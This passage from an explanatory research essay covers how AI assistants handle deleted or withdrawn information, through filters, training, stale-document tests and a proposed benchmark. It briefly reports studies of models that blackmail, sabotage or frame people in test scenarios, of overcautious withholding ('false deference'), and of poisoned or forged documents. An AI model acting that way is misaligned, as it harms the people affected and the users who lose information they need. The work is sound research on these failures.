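| Preference training | Teach distinctions that are hard to put into a rule | Settle cases on which the people comparing answers disagree |

### Filtering what the assistant retrieves

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) compared filters with written instructions for AI agents that have long-term memory. They gave five memory systems a revoked company policy and its replacement. One revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent then read what the memory returned and chose between a safe action and one that only the revoked policy allowed.

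Two of the systems, one with a changed setting, returned policies they had marked as revoked and ranked them above the replacements. The table shows how often agents running on nine models then took the unsafe action.

| What the researchers added | Unsafe actions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the action the agent had chosen | 18.1% |
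| A filter that dropped records marked as revoked | 0% |

The instruction did little because the agent saw both policies without the mark and couldn't tell which one was current. This is weak evidence that an instruction would also do little when it comes with a clear label.

The filter works only if the revocation is marked. When the researchers described the change of policy only in ordinary prose, three of the five systems never recorded a revocation. A deleted web page is usually closer to this unmarked case, since the assistant may find only an error. The researchers also built a guard that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. It stopped some unsafe actions that the filter couldn't, but it sometimes withheld the current policy. An early version guessed a record's age from its place in the search results, and with one system this raised the rate of unsafe actions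 from 0% to 100%.

A filter that removed every withdrawn source would also hide the minister's promise and the retracted drug trial. It is better to label most withdrawn sources and let the model decide, and to redact only information that no answer needs, such as leaked passwords.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that the label also has to reach every place the assistant stores information, including its memory and tools.

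### Training on a written rule

A developer could write a rule that the assistant should leave out information that private people have withdrawn, keep discussing what officials have withdrawn, and make an exception when users need the material to protect themselves. The developer would then write or generate conversations in which an assistant follows the rule, and train the model on them.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to write such examples, though it concerns worse conduct than repeating a deleted post. It used invented scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios lowered its rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons,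 the rate fell to about 3%.

A much smaller set of examples, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. Claude had revised the answer in each example against the relevant part of its constitution. Without that revision, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Training examples about withdrawal should therefore explain why the assistant leaves out the woman's post but quotes the minister. A model trained only on the omissions might learn to withhold information whenever the word "deleted" appears.

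Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios very like the test improved the test score without improving behaviour on a broader set of checks. A developer should keep the test scenarios out of the training data, and also leave out at least one kind of withdrawal, such as those involving code repositories, to see whether the assistant applies the rule to cases it wasn't trained on.

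Vague wording causes a different problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that a model uses its training data to interpret a general principle, so it may favour views that are common in that data. For example, "private person" could include or exclude a shopkeeper with 3,000 followers.

A developer can also apply a rule without any training, by making the model check information before sharing it. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a check that lists each piece of information, who would receive it and whether sharing it is appropriate. The check cut GPT-4o's leaks on a privacy benchmark from 33% to 8%. A looser prompt, which asked models to reason about what to share, also reduced leaks but sometimes made them withhold information needed for the task.

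### Training on preferences

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the one they prefer more likely. For a deleted post, both answers could be accurate and differ only in whether they include information from the post.

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used this approach for agents that write messages on a user's behalf. They recruited 599 people to compare 1,350 pairs of messages and mark whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something useful. They then trained small models with two kinds of reward based on those judgements. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

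| Version | Leaked | Omitted something useful | Did neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Rewarded by a model that had learned from the judgements | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Rewarded by a model that read the judgements on each scenario | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Both rewards halved the leaks, but the first did so partly by making the model withhold more. A developer who measured only leaks would have picked the less useful model.

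Training of this kind may not need much data. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used about 700 synthetic examples with an automatic reward, and the improvement carried over to a separate benchmark. But the improvement varied by model. In Microsoft's figures for this method, leaks fell from 50.3% to 33.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model but stayed at about 18% in an 8-billion-parameter one. *PrivAct* (2026) reports 12.32% less leakage at similar helpfulness from another form of preference training.

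Rewards can also miss hints about private details. He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, ran a shopping agent in pairs of situations that differed only in the customer's private details. A second model, shown what the shop saw, guessed which situation was real and was right about 78% of the time (chance is 50%). It still beat chance when an automatic judge had found no disclosure, because the agent had paraphrased the facts. For instance, after a user described a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the shop that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

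The researchers then rewarded the agent for completing its task while making the two situations hard to tell apart. On tasks that required talking to the shop's own assistant, correct guesses fell from about 90% to 52%, and the agent completed more of its tasks than before. This training suits the woman's diagnosis. An assistant trained with and without her deleted post would learn to give a stranger the same answer in both cases, so its refusals would reveal nothing. The same training would be wrong for the minister's promise, because voters should hear about it.

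### Outdated guidance as the nearest experiment

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether models stop relying on official guidance after it has changed. They collected 317 reversals (87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms). They first asked a model each question without documents. If it answered correctly, they gave it an outdated document and asked again.

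Twelve models took only the first part of the test, on medical questions. They got 88–100% right when the guidance had changed long ago, and 61–90% when the change was recent. Four open-weight models then read outdated documents in all four fields and were told to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. They abandoned 17–91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and field. GPT-5.5 did no better in medicine, where it abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers.

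Those figures partly measure obedience, since the models were following an instruction. Without the instruction, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated medical documents fell from 66% to 30% in one of the smaller models and from 75% to 37% in another.

Another test changed only the date. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed a model the same old document twice. In one version the question came while the guidance was still in force, and in the other it came after the guidance had ended. They measured

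gap = share of old answers while the guidance was valid − share of old answers afterwards

A gap of 1 means that the model always switched at the right time, and 0 means that the date made no difference.

| Model | Dates only | Told in a sentence when the guidance ended | Told in a small table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
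| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The larger models could use information about validity almost perfectly when it was in the prompt. The low scores for dates alone are less surprising than they look, because two dates don't show that anything changed between them, and a model would have to know that already.

A developer should therefore give the model a plain statement, such as "the author deleted this post on 3 June", instead of leaving it to compare the date of a saved copy with an error message. This may not be enough for a small model. When the researchers asked the smaller Llama model about each document's status, it correctly called all 87 outdated medical documents superseded, but it also called 39 of the 87 current ones superseded, which resembles false deference. In a separate prompt, the same model still failed 35 of 53 questions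 after reading an outdated document.

Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but the system never chose the current document when the dates were wrong. Forged withdrawal notices could mislead an assistant in a similar way.

A document its owner has withdrawn differs from an outdated one. When a medical body changes its advice, a new correct answer replaces the old one, and the body usually wants everyone to hear about the change. The woman's post was true in March and still is, so no newer answer replaces it, and she would rather nobody mentioned the deletion. The right answer about a drug is also the same for every user, but the assistant should respond differently to a stranger than to the friend who pasted in her post.

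### A test made from matched pairs

No published benchmark seems to measure whether assistants defer when someone other than their own user withdraws information. Bemula and MemCut test users' own requests, and the tests on retracted papers mostly measure accuracy. The test proposed below is meant to measure that deference.

The two examples in each pair would have the same question, user and document, and differ only in what happened to the source. Suppose a bookseller once posted an unflattering story about a former boss, and a user asks what the bookseller has written about her working life.

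| What the assistant learns | Proposed answer |
| --- | --- |
| The post is still up | Include the story |
| She deleted it and gave no reason | Leave it out |
| She deleted it and wrote that it was untrue | Leave it out, but correct it if the user brings it up |
| The company hosting her page closed, and the whole site disappeared | Include the story and mention that the page is no longer online |
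| The boss used a false copyright claim to get it out of a search engine, but it is still on her page | Include the story |

Each of the last four rows makes a pair with the first. The story is deliberately less sensitive than a diagnosis. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule on private information, an assistant would withhold a diagnosis even without a deletion, so the pair couldn't show whether the deletion had any effect.

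Other pairs would use a minister's promise or a government dataset. In these pairs, the assistant should use the material in both versions and mention the withdrawal in the second. Without them, an assistant could score well by avoiding anything labelled as deleted.

The two versions also need to look alike. If only the deleted post carries a label, a model might react to any label, so the live post should carry a label of the same length saying that the page was online on 3 June. A few live posts should contain the word "deleted" for some other reason, such as a complaint about a lost photo.

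Testing with invented people protects real ones and ensures that the model knows nothing about the test subjects beforehand. But the test then covers only documents the assistant retrieves. To test information learned in training, researchers could first train a model on the invented posts, although it may handle newly taught facts differently from older ones.

A smaller live version could use real web pages. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published posts from accounts they controlled, deleted them within four weeks of the end of each phase, then queried ten AI search platforms again to see whether the material still appeared. They did this to clean up after their study, but the same steps would show whether a commercial assistant keeps using material after its owner deletes it.

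### What to measure

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference when warranted | Answers that leave out what they should | All questions that warrant deference |
| False deference | Answers that leave out what they should include | All questions that don't warrant deference |
| Notice given | Answers that mention the withdrawal | All questions on which the assistant should mention it |
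| Leakage | Conversations in which the material comes out later | All conversations in which the first answer rightly left it out |

The test should also count unwanted notices, such as telling the user that the bookseller deleted a story about her boss.

No single measure is enough. An assistant that left out every document would score 100% for deference when warranted, but also 100% for false deference. A combined score can guard against this by passing a pair only if the assistant handles both versions correctly, so this assistant would pass no pairs.

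To measure leakage, the tester could ask a fixed set of follow-up questions, such as "Is that all?" and "Did she ever fall out with an employer?", and then ask them again in a new session. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) does something similar for deleted memories, but counts only exact recovery of the target, so it would miss an answer such as "she had a difficult time in an earlier job". The method that He and colleagues used can catch such hints. A second model would read the assistant's answers and guess whether the deleted post contained the real story or an altered one. If it guessed right clearly more than half the time, the answers would be leaking information about the post.

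### How many deferrals would be mistaken?

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and 50 of them warrant deference. The assistant defers on 90% of those 50, which is 45. It also defers by mistake on 3% of the other 950, which is 28.5. The mistaken share of all its deferrals is

28.5 ÷ (45 + 28.5) = 28.5 ÷ 73.5 ≈ 39%.

| Questions in 1,000 that warrant deference | False deference | Correct deferrals | Mistaken deferrals | Mistaken share |
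| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 45 | 28.5 | 39% |
| 50 | 10% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 5 | 3% | 4.5 | 29.9 | 87% |
| 500 | 3% | 450 | 15 | 3% |

A test would produce roughly the results in the last row if half of its questions warranted deference. The same assistant would look more than ten times better on the test than in use. Developers should therefore publish the two rates and estimate the mistaken share from real traffic. Nobody seems to have measured how many real questions warrant deference, and 50 in 1,000 is probably too high for an assistant that people mostly use for homework and code.

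Whether 39% is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes do. The assistant also fails to defer in five cases where it should. If each of those failures does 20 times as much harm as a needless omission, as in the earlier diagnosis example, together they do as much harm as 100 needless omissions, more than the 28.5 the assistant makes. But if the omissions included politicians' promises or drug warnings, they could easily do more harm than the failures.

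The size of the test matters too. If an assistant gets 10% wrong on 400 pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. For a measured rate of 3%, the range is about 1.3% to 4.7%. That sounds narrow, but it would put the mistaken share in the first example anywhere from 22% to 50%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 4,500 pairs.

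This calculation treats the pairs as independent. If researchers made the 400 pairs from only 40 stories, and an assistant tended to get every version of a story right or wrong together, the margin around 10% could be as wide as 9 points. Adding new stories would therefore narrow the margin more than adding new versions of old ones.

Testers should also ask each question several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. According to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), GPT-5's privacy violations reached 9.6% over 40 tasks, and 25.1% when researchers ran the same prompt five times.

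### Who should write the answer key?

People agree more easily on whether an answer contains a fact than on whether it should. Xie and colleagues' automatic judge matched the human verdict on 98 of 100 items from Bemula. In PrivacyAlign, two people judging whether a message leaked something sensitive agreed only about 78% of the time.

If those people were equally reliable and judged independently, 78% agreement would mean that each matched the majority view about 87% of the time. An assistant that always followed the majority would then disagree with any one of them on about one message in eight. A measured false deference rate of 10% could therefore come partly from disagreement over the answer key.

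Ahmed and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to only 76% of responses at first, even though their task was easier because the questions had official answers. A third person settled the rest, but the bookseller's story has no official answer to look up, so a third person would only add another opinion.

The developer shouldn't write the answer key alone, because it has an interest in choosing answers that suit its product. Paid annotators are more independent, but those in PrivacyAlign all spoke fluent English. Tamber and colleagues also warn that privacy norms may be "pluralistic, not just noisy". If so, averaging the annotators' votes would hide a real disagreement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests jury deliberation as a possible remedy for a bias towards majority views, and *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public have a continuing role in writing the document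 that guides a model.

A mixed panel seems the most practical option for this test. It could include people who have deleted posts, people whom others have written about, journalists and archivists. The scenarios should state the relevant facts, such as whether other sites still quote the post, so that panelists don't disagree merely because they imagined different situations. The panel would discuss each case before voting.

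The test could mark answers right or wrong where at least 80% of the panel agreed. That threshold is arbitrary, but the test needs one. Contested cases shouldn't count towards false deference. For those, the developer could instead publish how often its assistant took each side, and check that the assistant treated people alike whatever their politics. An assistant should still fail a contested case if it lied, or if it declined to share something and then accidentally revealed it.

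The developer could also publish separate scores for keys based on consent, the public record, context and notice. An assistant that repeated a cook's deleted recipe would lose marks under the consent key and gain them under the record key, so users could see which view the assistant's answers were closest to. The developer should publish all four keys before the test begins. Otherwise it could wait for the results and advertise the highest score.
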